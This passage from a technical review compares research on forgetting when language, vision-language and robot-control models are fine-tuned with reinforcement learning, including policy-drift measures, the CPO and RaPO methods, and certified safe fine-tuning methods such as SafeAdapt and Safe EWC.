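| PPO with cloning | 1 million | 0.91 | 0.74 |

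With the KL penalty, the robot needed half as much practice to match the final PPO result. It learned faster, but this does not clearly show whether the penalty reduced forgetting. The model trained with the penalty did not start from the model it was imitating, so it was learning new behaviour through the penalty, as in the original use of kickstarting.

The run that began with the demonstration-trained model had more skill to lose, yet its success rose in familiar scenes and in every group of altered ones. It improved more slowly than the guided versions, and the study suggests this may be because an adapter that has already fitted the demonstrations is harder to change. All these tests measured only the task being trained, so they don't show what happened to the robot's other skills. Most configurations also had only two training seeds.

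### A benchmark on which reinforcement learning forgets

Luo and colleagues argue that earlier studies understated forgetting. Lai and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL on datasets two to seven years older than the model, so it may have seen similar material in pre-training and could therefore retain it easily. Another study drew its conclusions from a single jigsaw task.

Their own benchmark, MRCL (for Multimodal Reasoning Continual Learning), consists of five tasks that a model learns in turn: answering questions about medical images, finding the shortest path through a grid, solving geometry problems, assembling visual puzzles and reading financial charts. The researchers chose the tasks by three criteria. The datasets had to be recent, and all five date from May to October 2025. The base model had to do badly enough on them to leave room for improvement. And the correct answers had to be fairly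 surprising to the model, which the researchers measured by the average negative log-probability of each token (a word or part of a word) in the answer:

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\log p(y_t \mid c,\, y_{<t})$$

Here $c$ is the question with its image, and $y_1$ to $y_L$ are the tokens of the correct answer. These criteria make earlier exposure less likely but don't rule it out, since the technical report on the base model, Qwen3-VL, only appeared in November 2025. A high value can also come from an unusual answer format.

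Luo and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3-VL by supervised fine-tuning, by GRPO, and by GSPO, a related algorithm that treats each answer as a whole when it limits the size of an update. Applying Hu and colleagues' formula to the published accuracies gives the average loss on the four earlier tasks, in percentage points:

| Model size | Supervised fine-tuning | GRPO | GSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
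| 2 billion | 27.8 | 14.5 | 18.5 |
| 4 billion | 28.1 | 13.6 | 17.7 |
| 8 billion | 25.0 | 11.9 | 17.3 |

Models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning forgot roughly half to two-thirds as much as those fine-tuned with supervised learning, but still far more than the robot models. On the same sequence, Luo and colleagues' method for protecting earlier tasks reduced forgetting to 3.0 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 2.2 for the 8-billion-parameter model, so these two had enough capacity for all five tasks. The 2-billion-parameter model still lost 14.4 points, about as much as with GRPO.

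More than half of each total for the 4-billion-parameter model comes from the grid task. After GRPO training on the grids, the model solved 46 per cent of them. Its accuracy fell to 11 per cent after one round of geometry training and was 15 per cent at the end of the sequence, below the 21 per cent it scored before any fine-tuning. Under GSPO, grid accuracy fell from 86 to 43 per cent.

The grid task's scoring exaggerates the change in behaviour, because an answer counts only if every step of the path is right. If a model's accuracy per step fell from 98 to 92 per cent on a ten-step path, and errors were independent, its success on whole paths would fall from 82 to 43 per cent. Without the grid task, the 4-billion-parameter model's average losses are 15.1 points with supervised fine-tuning, 7.8 with GRPO and 9.3 with GSPO.

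The model also lost abilities from pre-training. Its average on eleven outside scores fell from 59.5 per cent to 44.9 after supervised fine-tuning, 53.1 after GRPO and 50.9 after GSPO. Individual scores moved in both directions. With GRPO, one mathematics score rose from 56.9 to 65.1, while accuracy on questions about real-world scenes dropped from 68.2 to 47.6.

### Why the studies reach different conclusions

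Both sides agree that reinforcement learning forgets less than supervised fine-tuning, as it did in every comparison above. Even on MRCL, the 4-billion-parameter model forgot less with GSPO than with supervised fine-tuning, although it had learned more, averaging 70.1 per cent rather than 62.8 per cent just after each task. The two sides disagree about whether the remaining loss is small enough to ignore.

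The size of the advantage on MRCL is uncertain because Luo and colleagues asked the supervised models to answer immediately and the other models to reason step by step first. On the grid task, this difference in prompting alone raised the untrained 4-billion-parameter model's score from 3 to 21 per cent.

Models forgot much more on MRCL than on LIBERO, and how much they learned does not explain the difference. OpenVLA-OFT gained 37.6 points on the LIBERO object tasks and lost 1.0, while the 4-billion-parameter model trained with GSPO gained 35.6 points on MRCL and lost 17.7.

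LoRA is a more plausible reason. Hu and colleagues used it in all their main experiments, while Luo and colleagues trained every parameter at a quarter of the learning rate. The collapse without LoRA in the robot study probably overstates how much LoRA helps, but the losses on MRCL suggest that training every parameter can cause substantial forgetting even when the model doesn't collapse.

Task variety is the other strong candidate explanation. A robot whose tasks all involve moving bowls can reuse nearly everything it has learned, whereas a model that goes from medical images to grid paths to geometry needs different knowledge and a different form of answer each time. Familiarity, which Luo and colleagues emphasise, is harder to assess. They compare how surprising the answers are with those in the older benchmark, but the two benchmarks also differ in their tasks.

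The number of training stages probably matters too. Shenfeld and colleagues tested old abilities after one new task, while MRCL has five tasks in a row. With GRPO, the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on medical images fell from 71.0 to 65.2 per cent after the next task and to 60.6 per cent by the end, so moderate losses can add up. But the collapse on the grid task took only one further stage.

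Larger models may forget less, but MRCL's results don't establish this. With GRPO, the largest model forgot slightly less than the smallest, but the 8-billion-parameter model trained for 400 steps on most tasks and the others for 600. All these models are also small by current standards.

To separate most of these explanations, researchers could train on MRCL with LoRA, and on LIBERO without LoRA at a learning rate chosen for full training. Until someone reports those results, engineers have good reason to expect little forgetting when they train a LoRA adapter on a few similar tasks, but not when they train all the parameters on a varied sequence of tasks.

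### Late stages that the model cannot reach yet

These experiments leave the state coverage gap largely untested in large models. LIBERO's long-horizon tasks have several stages, such as putting a bowl in a drawer and then closing it, but the model already completed these tasks in 83 per cent of attempts before reinforcement learning began, so it practised the late stages from the start of training. Hu and colleagues deliberately chose training tasks on which the model already had some success.

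Their closest evidence comes from tasks that the model had not yet trained on. On the LIBERO object set, success on the next task was on average 7 points higher than at the start, so training on other tasks had improved behaviour on unvisited states. But the next task always involved putting another grocery item in the same basket, so this result doesn't show that the improvement would extend to a different movement, such as opening a drawer before grasping anything.

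A proper test would need a model that can reliably grasp the cylinder when the drawer is open but cannot open the drawer. It would also need a reward for partial progress, because with GRPO and a reward only for finishing the task, every attempt would fail and the model would neither learn nor forget. If the robot also earned a reward for moving the drawer, training would change the model's parameters while the cylinder was still out of reach. The researchers could then test the grasp by itself at intervals, in training runs with and without LoRA.

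## On which inputs must the new policy stay close to the old one?

Nobody can test a large pre-trained model on all its old tasks, because nobody can list them all. Shenfeld and colleagues claim that we can predict how much the model has forgotten without testing it on old tasks, by measuring the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models on the new task's inputs, whatever the training method. Luo and colleagues object that forgetting is a change in behaviour on old inputs, which can be large even when behaviour on the new inputs has barely changed.

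### Drift on the new task as a predictor

Shenfeld and colleagues used a small network so that they could train many models to completion. The network had already learned to identify items of clothing and to tell even digits from odd ones. They fine-tuned it on the digits alone, then measured how much it had forgotten about clothing. The network answered with a digit, and any even digit was a correct answer to a picture of an even one. Many different policies could therefore achieve a perfect score, just as a language model can phrase a correct answer in many ways.

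The researchers measured a small network's drift on pictures of digits as $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)$, where $\pi_0$ is the policy before fine-tuning and $\pi$ the policy afterwards. A quadratic curve in this drift accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning produced points on the same curve, as did two different sets of correct labels. The reverse divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$, accounted for 93 per cent of the variation, while changes in the weights accounted for at most 58 per cent and changes in hidden activations for at most 55 per cent. In the experiments with language models, a quadratic curve in the original drift measure accounted for 71 per cent, and the researchers attribute the weaker fit to noise in their estimates.

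Such a correlation could arise just because longer training increases both drift and forgetting. The researchers therefore worked out which correct labels were closest to the original network's answers and used them for supervised fine-tuning. The network then forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. This is stronger evidence than the curve because the researchers deliberately reduced drift and forgetting fell.

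Reinforcement learning tends to find a nearby solution because it starts from answers the model already gives. Suppose a model gives a correct answer in wording A 60 per cent of the time and in wording B 20 per cent of the time, and is otherwise wrong. If we sample its answers and keep only the correct ones, we get A 75 per cent of the time and B 25 per cent. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that no other distribution without wrong answers is closer to the original. For any such distribution $q$,

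$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, \pi_0) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, \pi_{\text{kept}}) - \ln P_0(\text{correct})$$

where $\pi_{\text{kept}}$ is the distribution of the kept answers and $P_0(\text{correct})$ is 0.8. The last term is the same for every $q$, and the one before it is zero only if $q$ equals $\pi_{\text{kept}}$. The smallest possible divergence is therefore about 0.22 nats. Supervised training on wording B alone would lead to a divergence of 1.61 nats.

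Under certain conditions, including a reward of 0 or 1 and a convex set of available policies, repeated policy-gradient updates also converge to the policy closest to the old one among those that always earn the reward. Neural networks do not generally meet the convexity condition. This result covers only the new task's inputs, and Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet explain why drift on those inputs should damage old skills.

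### When drift on new and old inputs differs

A hypothetical policy for the robot arm shows how much the two kinds of drift can differ. One parameter $u$ affects two skills. With the drawer closed, the arm pulls the handle with probability $\sigma(u)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. With the drawer open, it grasps the cylinder with probability $\sigma(2.2 - 10u)$. Fine-tuning starts at $u = 0$ and raises $u$ to improve the pull.

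| $u$ | Probability of pulling | Probability of grasping | Drift, drawer closed | Drift, drawer open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.001 | 0.06 |
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.005 | 0.29 |

At $u = 0.2$, the drift with the drawer open is almost 60 times the drift with it closed. A KL penalty on closed-drawer states would be only 0.005 times its weight, even though the arm has lost more than a third of its grasps.

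However, both drifts rise with $u$, so measuring them in a few runs would let an engineer predict one from the other. New-task drift can therefore predict forgetting well and still be a poor thing to penalise. The relationship also depends on the pair of tasks. If the 10 in the formula were a 1, the same drift with the drawer closed would accompany a fall in grasping from 0.90 to only 0.88.

Luo and colleagues accept that drift on current inputs is a fair substitute when the new and old inputs are similar enough. We can make this precise. If no input is more than $c$ times as common in the old task as in the new one, then

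$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{old inputs}}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\right] \le c\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{new inputs}}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\right]$$

If one in twenty of the new inputs is drawn at random from the old ones, $c$ is at most 20, so a drift of 0.001 on the new data means a drift of at most 0.02 on the old data. If the new data leave out some old inputs altogether, no finite $c$ exists and the guarantee no longer holds.

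Kickstarting and replay by behavioural cloning differ in the same way: kickstarting penalises drift on current states, while replay penalises it on old ones. In NetHack, the kickstarted agent lost its skill at Sokoban and the cloning agent kept it, as we would expect if the objection is right. The optional KL penalty in GRPO resembles kickstarting, but with the two policies in the opposite order.

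### Does the usual penalty reduce forgetting?

Luo and colleagues trained models on MRCL, their sequence of five tasks, with and without GRPO's KL penalty. They conclude that the penalty doesn't reduce forgetting and makes the new tasks harder to learn. The accuracies they report, in per cent, support only part of this conclusion. The last column is calculated from the other two and is in percentage points.

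| Model and training | Average just after each task | Average at the end | Average loss on the four earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters, no penalty | 55.9 | 44.3 | 14.5 |
| 2 billion parameters, with penalty | 48.8 | 42.3 | 8.1 |
| 4 billion parameters, no penalty | 59.3 | 48.5 | 13.6 |
| 4 billion parameters, with penalty | 58.7 | 52.2 | 8.2 |

With the penalty, the smaller model learned much less, so it had less to forget. The larger model learned almost as much as it did without the penalty, forgot less on each of the four earlier tasks, and finished 3.7 points higher. The study reports no margins of error, so these differences may be partly due to chance, but they do not suggest that a penalty on current inputs is useless.

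Luo and colleagues also say that Shenfeld and colleagues credit the KL penalty with part of reinforcement learning's advantage. But Shenfeld and colleagues trained without the penalty, and their claim is about how far a model ends up from its starting point. Testing the objection directly would require measuring drift on old inputs in the runs with the penalty, but Luo and colleagues report that drift only for GSPO and their own method.

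### A bound on forgetting

The theoretical case for old inputs is a guarantee. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected reward of policy $\pi$ on the old task, $B$ the largest possible difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt, and $H$ the maximum number of tokens in an answer. Luo and colleagues prove that

$$\left|J(\pi_{\text{old}}) - J(\pi)\right| \le B\sqrt{\frac{H\,\bar{D}}{2}}$$

Here $\bar{D}$ is the average of $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{old}} \,\|\, \pi)$ per token, on old prompts and over text that the old policy would write.

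The proof starts with a single prompt, for which each policy defines a probability distribution over complete answers. The *total variation* between these distributions is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any set of answers. The difference in expected reward is at most $B$ times this gap, and Pinsker's inequality limits the gap to the square root of half the KL divergence between complete answers. The bound still holds after averaging over prompts, because an average of square roots never exceeds the square root of the average. The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens, and the divergence between complete answers is $H\bar{D}$.

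With rewards between 0 and 1 and answers of 100 tokens, a drift of 0.0002 per token limits the loss to 0.1. At a drift of 0.01, the limit is 0.71. From 0.02 upwards, it is at least 1, which is uninformative because the loss cannot exceed 1 anyway. Answers in training could be up to 2,048 tokens long, and at that length the average drift would have to be about 0.00001 per token to guarantee a loss of at most 0.1.

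The bound also works in only one direction. Little drift on old inputs guarantees little forgetting, but a model can drift far without forgetting anything, for instance by wording the same correct answers differently. The bound is therefore a good reason to care about old inputs but little help in deciding how much drift to accept.

### Continual Policy Optimization

Measuring drift on old inputs requires old prompts, which Luo and colleagues assume are no longer available. EWC approximates this drift with a penalty on parameter changes, but it first needs old data to calculate each parameter's importance. Luo and colleagues' method, Continual Policy Optimization (CPO), replaces importance with how far each parameter moved while the model was learning the previous task, which is easier to compute.

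After each task, CPO ranks the parameters within each weight matrix or other block by the size of their change. It adds the top 2.5 per cent to a protected set $S$, or the top 10 per cent for the smallest model, and they stay there for the rest of the sequence. During the next task, it minimises

$$L(\theta) = L_{\mathrm{RL}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{|S|}\sum_{k \in S}\left|\theta_k - \theta_{k,\text{prev}}\right|$$

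where $|S|$ is the number of protected parameters, $\theta_{k,\text{prev}}$ is the value of parameter $k$ at the end of the previous task, and $\lambda$ is 100. This is a masked L1 penalty: "masked" because it covers only the protected set, and "L1" because it adds up absolute changes. A penalty on squared changes pulls less and less as a parameter gets closer to its old value, so many protected parameters can shift slightly. The L1 penalty pulls equally hard at any distance, which keeps most of them almost exactly where they were.

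Movement is a valid stand-in for importance only under an assumption. For plain gradient descent, Luo and colleagues derive

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\Delta\theta_k)^2\right] = \eta^2\,\sigma_A^2\,C_k\,F_k$$

where $\Delta\theta_k$ is the parameter's movement, $F_k$ its importance, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\sigma_A^2$ the average squared advantage. The coefficient $C_k$ depends on how steadily the reward pushes the parameter in one direction and how noisy its updates are. If $C_k$ is about the same for all parameters, those that move most are also the most important.

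$C_k$ may differ between parameters, because steady gradients add up while random ones largely cancel. Take two equally important parameters over 600 updates. If one has an average gradient a tenth of its typical size and the other has an average gradient of zero, the formula gives the first about seven times the squared movement. An appendix shows that $C_k$ need not be equal for every parameter, as long as parameters with fairly large $C_k$ account for much of the total importance. But the experiments used AdamW, an optimiser that scales each parameter's steps by the typical size of its gradients, which should weaken the link between movement and importance.

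One result also casts doubt on the approximation that CPO shares with EWC. In Shenfeld and colleagues' small network, weight changes scaled by each weight's importance to the old task accounted for only 58 per cent of the variation in forgetting.

Even so, the choice of parameters clearly mattered on MRCL. With GSPO alone, the 4-billion-parameter model's final average was 55.9 per cent. Adding CPO's penalty raised it to 67.3. Protecting a random set of parameters of the same size gave 56.2, and penalising squared changes gave 57.4, although a different penalty weight might have improved that last result. All four versions learned the tasks about equally well, averaging 69 to 70 per cent just after training on each one. CPO also reduced drift on the earlier tasks' inputs, as intended.

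More than half of CPO's advantage over GSPO came from the grid task, where the model finished at 74 per cent instead of 43. On the visual puzzles, it finished 5 points lower. With the 8-billion-parameter model, CPO scored 67.5 per cent against 56.6 for the best baseline, and with the 2-billion-parameter model, 53.8 against 49.9. The baselines did not include EWC or replay, so the results do not show whether movement works as well as calculated importance or a small store of old prompts.

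CPO protects nothing during the first task, because the protected set is still empty. Later, it protects the parameters that changed most for the new tasks, which may not be the ones that matter for pre-trained abilities. The 4-billion-parameter model's average on the eleven outside scores nevertheless rose from 59.5 per cent before training to 64.3 per cent afterwards, but its accuracy on questions about real-world scenes fell from 68.2 to 49.4 per cent.

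### A reward for staying close

Lou, Guo and colleagues (May 2026), a separate team despite the similar name, also measured drift on current inputs in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, but used it to choose which correct answers to reward. They taught a 2-billion-parameter model to recognise 200 classes of object, 20 at a time. Some of its correct answers to the same picture had drifted much further from the previous task's policy than others. In the later tasks, rewarding only the correct answers with little drift reduced forgetting, and rewarding only those with a lot of drift increased it.

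Their method, Retention-aware Policy Optimization (RaPO), turns this into a graded bonus. For an answer $y$ of $m$ tokens to an input $x$, it calculates

$$d(y) = \max\left(0,\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{s=1}^{m}\log\frac{\pi(y_s \mid x, y_{<s})}{\pi_{\text{prev}}(y_s \mid x, y_{<s})}\right), \qquad R = R_{\text{task}} + 0.5\,e^{-20\,d(y)}$$

Two correct answers with drifts of 0.01 and 0.1 get bonuses of 0.41 and 0.07, so training favours the one closer to the old policy. A correct answer earns 1 point and the bonus never exceeds 0.5, so a wrong answer cannot score higher than a correct one in the same format by staying close. RaPO also scales its updates by a running average of the spread in rewards, carried over between tasks. The table gives results in per cent, averaged over three orderings of the classes. Forgetting is the average fall from the best accuracy on each earlier task.

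| Training | Final accuracy | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO without a KL penalty | 73.6 | 22.9 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 74.7 | 20.0 |
| The same, with the running average | 79.4 | 13.2 |
| The same, with the retention reward | 82.6 | 8.4 |
| RaPO (both additions) | 85.9 | 4.7 |

Lou and colleagues argue that the retention reward differs fundamentally from a KL penalty, because it changes which answers rank highest. The difference is smaller than this suggests. If the bonus fell in a straight line with the summed log-ratio of the whole answer, its average effect on the policy would be exactly that of a KL penalty:

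$$\nabla D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{prev}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{prev}}(y \mid x)}\;\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\right]$$

RaPO mainly changes the strength and shape of the pull towards the old policy. The study compares training with and without the KL penalty but does not vary the penalty's weight, so a stronger penalty might have produced part of the gain.

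The objection about inputs applies to RaPO in principle, because all its measurements come from the current task. But the experiments made current inputs a good substitute for old ones. Every prompt listed all the classes introduced so far, and the old and new pictures came from the same collection. After further training, a model trained with GRPO often gave an old object the name of a related class. Limiting changes in which listed name the model chooses for new pictures could plausibly prevent some of these mistakes on old pictures too. Lou and colleagues do not report drift on old inputs, which would show whether this happened. Even with inputs of this kind, the model trained with RaPO lost 25 points when it learned 200 bird species in 20 stages, compared with 47 for GRPO.

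MRCL would be a harder test because its training moves from medical images to grid paths. A robot arm in front of a closed drawer would be harder still. If every attempt fails, all the task rewards are equal, so the bonus alone determines which attempts the update favours. As with kickstarting, this would pull the arm back to its old, wrong behaviour at the handle and would not protect the grasp from being forgotten.

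## Does a control policy stay safe after it is fine-tuned on a new task?

A robot arm that learned to stop for a person's hand may no longer do so after fine-tuning on a drawer task. Testing its performance on that task, or whether it can still grasp objects well, would not reveal the change.

### Rewards and costs

Researchers usually describe such a problem with two numbers at each step: a reward for doing the task and a *cost* for breaking a safety rule. In a *constrained decision problem* (formally, a constrained Markov decision process), the agent must earn as much reward as it can while keeping its expected cost below a limit $d$:

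$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t C(s_t,a_t)\right] \le d$$

Suppose that moving near a hand has a cost of 1 and that the limit $d$ is 0.1. If we ignore the discount factor, an arm that moves near a hand once in every ten attempts stays within the limit. This is a soft constraint because it limits only the average cost, whereas a hard constraint would forbid every such movement.

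Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, extend the problem to a series of tasks. For every earlier task $k$, the current policy $\pi$ must satisfy

$$V_k^{\pi} \ge V_k^{\pi_k} - \epsilon \qquad \text{and} \qquad V_{C,k}^{\pi} \le d_k$$

Here $V_k^{\pi}$ is the policy's expected return on task $k$, $\pi_k$ is the best policy from when the agent trained on that task, and $\epsilon$ is the loss we are willing to accept. The expected cost is $V_{C,k}^{\pi}$, which has its own limit $d_k$. The cost limit also applies to the current task.

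Neither condition implies the other. An arm that never moves meets every cost limit but earns no reward, while one that handles the cylinder perfectly but ignores hands keeps its return and exceeds the cost limit.

### Why safe behaviour is easy to forget

A safe policy avoids hazards, so the data it collects rarely include the states where safe behaviour matters most. The rest of this argument is inferred from how the retention methods work, not from experimental results.

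Suppose a hand is in the workspace in one of every 10,000 states the arm visits. If an engineer stores 10,000 random states for replay by behavioural cloning, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of them contains a hand. EWC has a similar weakness because it averages each parameter's importance over the old states. If the arm stops for a hand with probability 0.999, the Fisher information for that choice is about 0.001. Because hands are rare, the choice adds only about 0.0000001 to the average. An everyday choice made with probability 0.7 adds about 0.21, so EWC's penalty would protect it about two million times as strongly. Kickstarting gives no direct protection unless hands appear during the new training.

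Relearning a safety behavior is also riskier than relearning a skill. An arm that forgets how to grasp loses time while it relearns, but one that forgets to stop near hands can relearn from its own experience only by moving near them and being penalized. If the new task has no such penalty, the arm won't relearn to stop at all.

In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) found that even agents learning a single toy problem periodically returned to catastrophic states, because they had forgotten about those states under a new policy. The researchers trained a separate "fear" model to predict the probability of an imminent catastrophe, and used its predictions as a penalty when training the agent's value function.

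The argument is weaker when the best route passes close to a hazard, because the agent then practises the safe action on every trip. It also applies mainly to data from a finished policy. Data from early training contains many more mistakes and near misses, so it may be more useful for preserving safety than data from the finished policy.

### A box of safe parameters

One way around the shortage of data is to list the dangerous situations directly. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) does this for small grid worlds. An engineer supplies a rule that labels an action unsafe if it has any chance of leading to an unsafe state at the next step. A state is safety-critical if at least one available action is unsafe. The policy counts as safe if its most probable action is safe in every safety-critical state.

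Their method, SafeAdapt, starts by using the rule to list every safety-critical state of the old task, together with its safe actions. It then looks for a region around the old parameters $\theta_{\text{old}}$ in which every policy is safe. The region is a box that lets each parameter $i$ move by up to $\alpha_i$ in either direction, and the method makes this box as large as it can:

$$\max_{\alpha}\; \sum_i \log \alpha_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad P_\theta(\text{safe actions} \mid s) > \frac{M}{1+M}$$

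The constraint must hold for every listed state $s$ and every $\theta$ in the box. $M$ is the largest number of safe actions in any listed state.

The threshold is stricter than one half because a policy can divide its probability among several safe actions. If it gives 0.3 to each of two safe actions and 0.4 to an unsafe one, the safe actions total 0.6, but the agent still takes the unsafe action because it is the most likely one. Requiring a total above two-thirds rules this out, because the more likely safe action must then have a probability above one-third and the unsafe action a probability below one-third.

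Checking every policy in the box one by one is impossible, so the method calculates with ranges. If a weight lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and its input lies between 2 and 3, their product lies between 1.8 and 3.3. Carrying such ranges through the whole network, a technique called *interval bound propagation*, gives a guaranteed lower limit on the probability of the safe actions. The technique is cautious because it allows for combinations of extreme values that may never occur together, so the resulting box can be smaller than necessary.

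Fine-tuning on the new task then uses ordinary PPO with one extra step. After each update, the method moves any parameter that has left the box back to the nearest edge:

$$\theta \leftarrow \text{clip}\left(\theta,\; \theta_{\text{old}} - \alpha,\; \theta_{\text{old}} + \alpha\right)$$

If a parameter started at 0.50 and may move by at most 0.03, an update that would take it to 0.56 is clipped to 0.53. This limit holds however large the reward is, whereas with EWC a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty for moving a parameter.

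### Safe states and safe episodes

Anisimov and colleagues measured safety in two ways. *Critical-state safety* is the share of safety-critical states in which the policy's preferred action is safe, whether or not the agent ever visits those states. *Trajectory safety* is the share of episodes in which the agent does nothing unsafe.

In Frozen Lake, the agent crosses a 4×4 grid to a goal while avoiding holes. In Poisoned Apple, it collects safe apples on a 5×5 grid while avoiding poisoned ones. The new task in each environment puts the holes or apples in different places. The table gives averages over ten runs.

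| Environment and policy | Critical-state safety, old task | Trajectory safety, old task | Reward, old task | Reward, new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, before fine-tuning | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Frozen Lake, unconstrained | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, EWC | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Poisoned Apple, before fine-tuning | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.96 | −0.04 |
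| Poisoned Apple, unconstrained | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Poisoned Apple, EWC | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 0.86 |
| Poisoned Apple, SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.96 |

After unconstrained fine-tuning in Frozen Lake, the policy was still safe in 88 per cent of critical states, but the agent avoided the holes on the old grid in only one run in ten and never reached the goal. One unsafe choice on the agent's route is enough to make a run unsafe. In Poisoned Apple, every old-task episode was safe after both unconstrained fine-tuning and EWC, yet the policies were unsafe in about 7 per cent of critical states. Testing only ordinary episodes would have missed these unsafe choices, which would have appeared only when something put the agent in a state those episodes did not reach.

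SafeAdapt preserved safety completely but preserved skill less well. In Poisoned Apple, the agent's reward on the old task fell by more than half, just as it did without any constraint.

SafeAdapt also had an advantage in the comparison that was unrelated to the box. Anisimov and colleagues first trained the old policy on the safety-critical states until it was safe in all of them, then used the complete list of those states to compute the box. EWC calculated its importances using at most 1,000 states from the original training. Testing EWC with importances calculated from the critical states, or behavioural cloning on those states, would show how much of the benefit comes from the certificate and how much from better coverage.

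### Limits of the certificate

The certificate covers only the old task, so the agent may still fall into the holes in the new grid, either during fine-tuning or afterwards. It also holds only if the agent always takes its most probable action, whereas PPO picks actions partly at random during training. The certificate doesn't guarantee good performance either, since the box may not contain any policy that does well on the new task.

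The labels cover only the next step, and every critical state must have at least one safe action. This suits an agent that can stop in any square. A fast-moving arm may be unable to stop when a collision is one step away, so the engineer would have to label earlier states as unsafe too.

The list must include every safety-critical state because fine-tuning can change the agent's route. If it included only the states that the old policy visited, the box would not guarantee safety in states that only the new policy reaches. A program can build the list by applying a rule such as "next to a hole, moving towards it is unsafe" to every state, but it can finish only if the number of states is finite and fairly small.

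That number can grow very quickly. Going from a 4×4 to an 8×8 Frozen Lake raises the number of positions from 16 to 64. In Poisoned Apple, the state also records which apples are left, so each extra apple can nearly double the number of states. An arm with seven joints, each divided into 100 positions, has $10^{14}$ possible poses, without counting its speed or the position of a hand. The method must bound the network's output in every listed state while it searches for the box, so the computation grows with the number of states. After that, moving a parameter back to the edge of the box takes little computation, however large the environment is. Anisimov and colleagues do not report computing times.

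On another set of Frozen Lake layouts, which included larger grids, SafeAdapt stayed perfectly safe on the old task at every size, but its success on the new task fell from 100 per cent on the 4×4 and 6×6 grids to 88 per cent on the 8×8 grid. With EWC, critical-state safety rose from 0.67 on the smallest grid to 0.79 on the largest, while trajectory safety fell from 0.30 to 0.12. Trajectory safety may have fallen because routes on larger grids are longer. If a route passes through ten critical states and the policy has an independent 0.79 probability of being safe in each, the agent completes the route safely only about 9 per cent of the time.

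### Speed limits for damaged robots

Most robots have too many states to list, so Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas (2025) combined EWC with a cost in *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods*. They tested this on two simulated robots, the two-legged HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant. Each robot earns reward for moving forward and incurs a cost when it exceeds a speed limit. Every million steps, the researchers removed the front or back legs or repaired the robot, so it had to learn a new way of moving and later return to an old one.

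Their method, *Safe EWC*, trains PPO with an EWC penalty and subtracts the cost from the reward:

$$r_{\text{safe}}(s,a) = r(s,a) - 5\,C(s,a)$$

They compared it with ordinary PPO plus EWC and with constrained policy optimisation (CPO), a safe-learning algorithm that chooses each update to keep the predicted cost within the limit. They measured forgetting as the percentage drop in reward between the end of one visit to a task and the start of the next.

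On the undamaged HalfCheetah, CPO had 47 per cent forgetting and a total cost of about 790. PPO with EWC had 26 per cent forgetting and a cost of about 25,000, while Safe EWC had 20 per cent forgetting and a cost of about 680. The CPO agent kept to the speed limit fairly well but lost much of its ability to run. The agent trained using PPO with EWC retained more of that ability but ran far too fast.

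The 2026 study compared eight methods. PPO-Lag and CPPO-PID are safe-learning methods that penalise cost and adjust the penalty during training according to how the cost compares with its limit. Cost-Fisher EWC, a variant of EWC, gives less protection to behaviour that had a high cost in the past. Here, forgetting means the drop in reward between visits, divided by the amount the reward had risen during training.

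| Method | HalfCheetah reward | HalfCheetah forgetting | HalfCheetah cost | Ant reward | Ant forgetting | Ant cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 0.242 | 7,368 | 3,282 | 0.022 | 9,181 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 0.588 | 496 | 2,709 | 0.303 | 886 |
| PPO-Lag | 1,554 | 0.284 | 831 | 2,676 | 0.001 | 1,010 |
| CPPO-PID | 1,488 | 0.242 | 577 | 2,689 | 0.013 | 801 |
| PPO with EWC | 2,037 | 0.242 | 6,423 | 3,645 | 0.008 | 11,062 |
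| PPO with replay | 505 | 0.173 | 667 | – | – | – |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.180 | 393 | 2,690 | 0.051 | 312 |
| Cost-Fisher EWC | 2,067 | 0.221 | 6,294 | 3,740 | 0.006 | 11,209 |

Coursey and colleagues conclude that safe-learning methods tend to forget a lot, and that continual learning methods without a safety mechanism often break the safety constraints. Both claims need qualifying.

The claim that safe methods forget more depends mainly on CPO's results. On HalfCheetah, CPPO-PID forgot exactly as much as plain PPO, and PPO-Lag forgot only slightly more. On Ant, both forgot less than PPO. CPO also builds on a different learning algorithm from the others, and on Ant it learned faster, so it had more performance to lose each time the task changed. Its forgetting may therefore have little to do with safety constraints.

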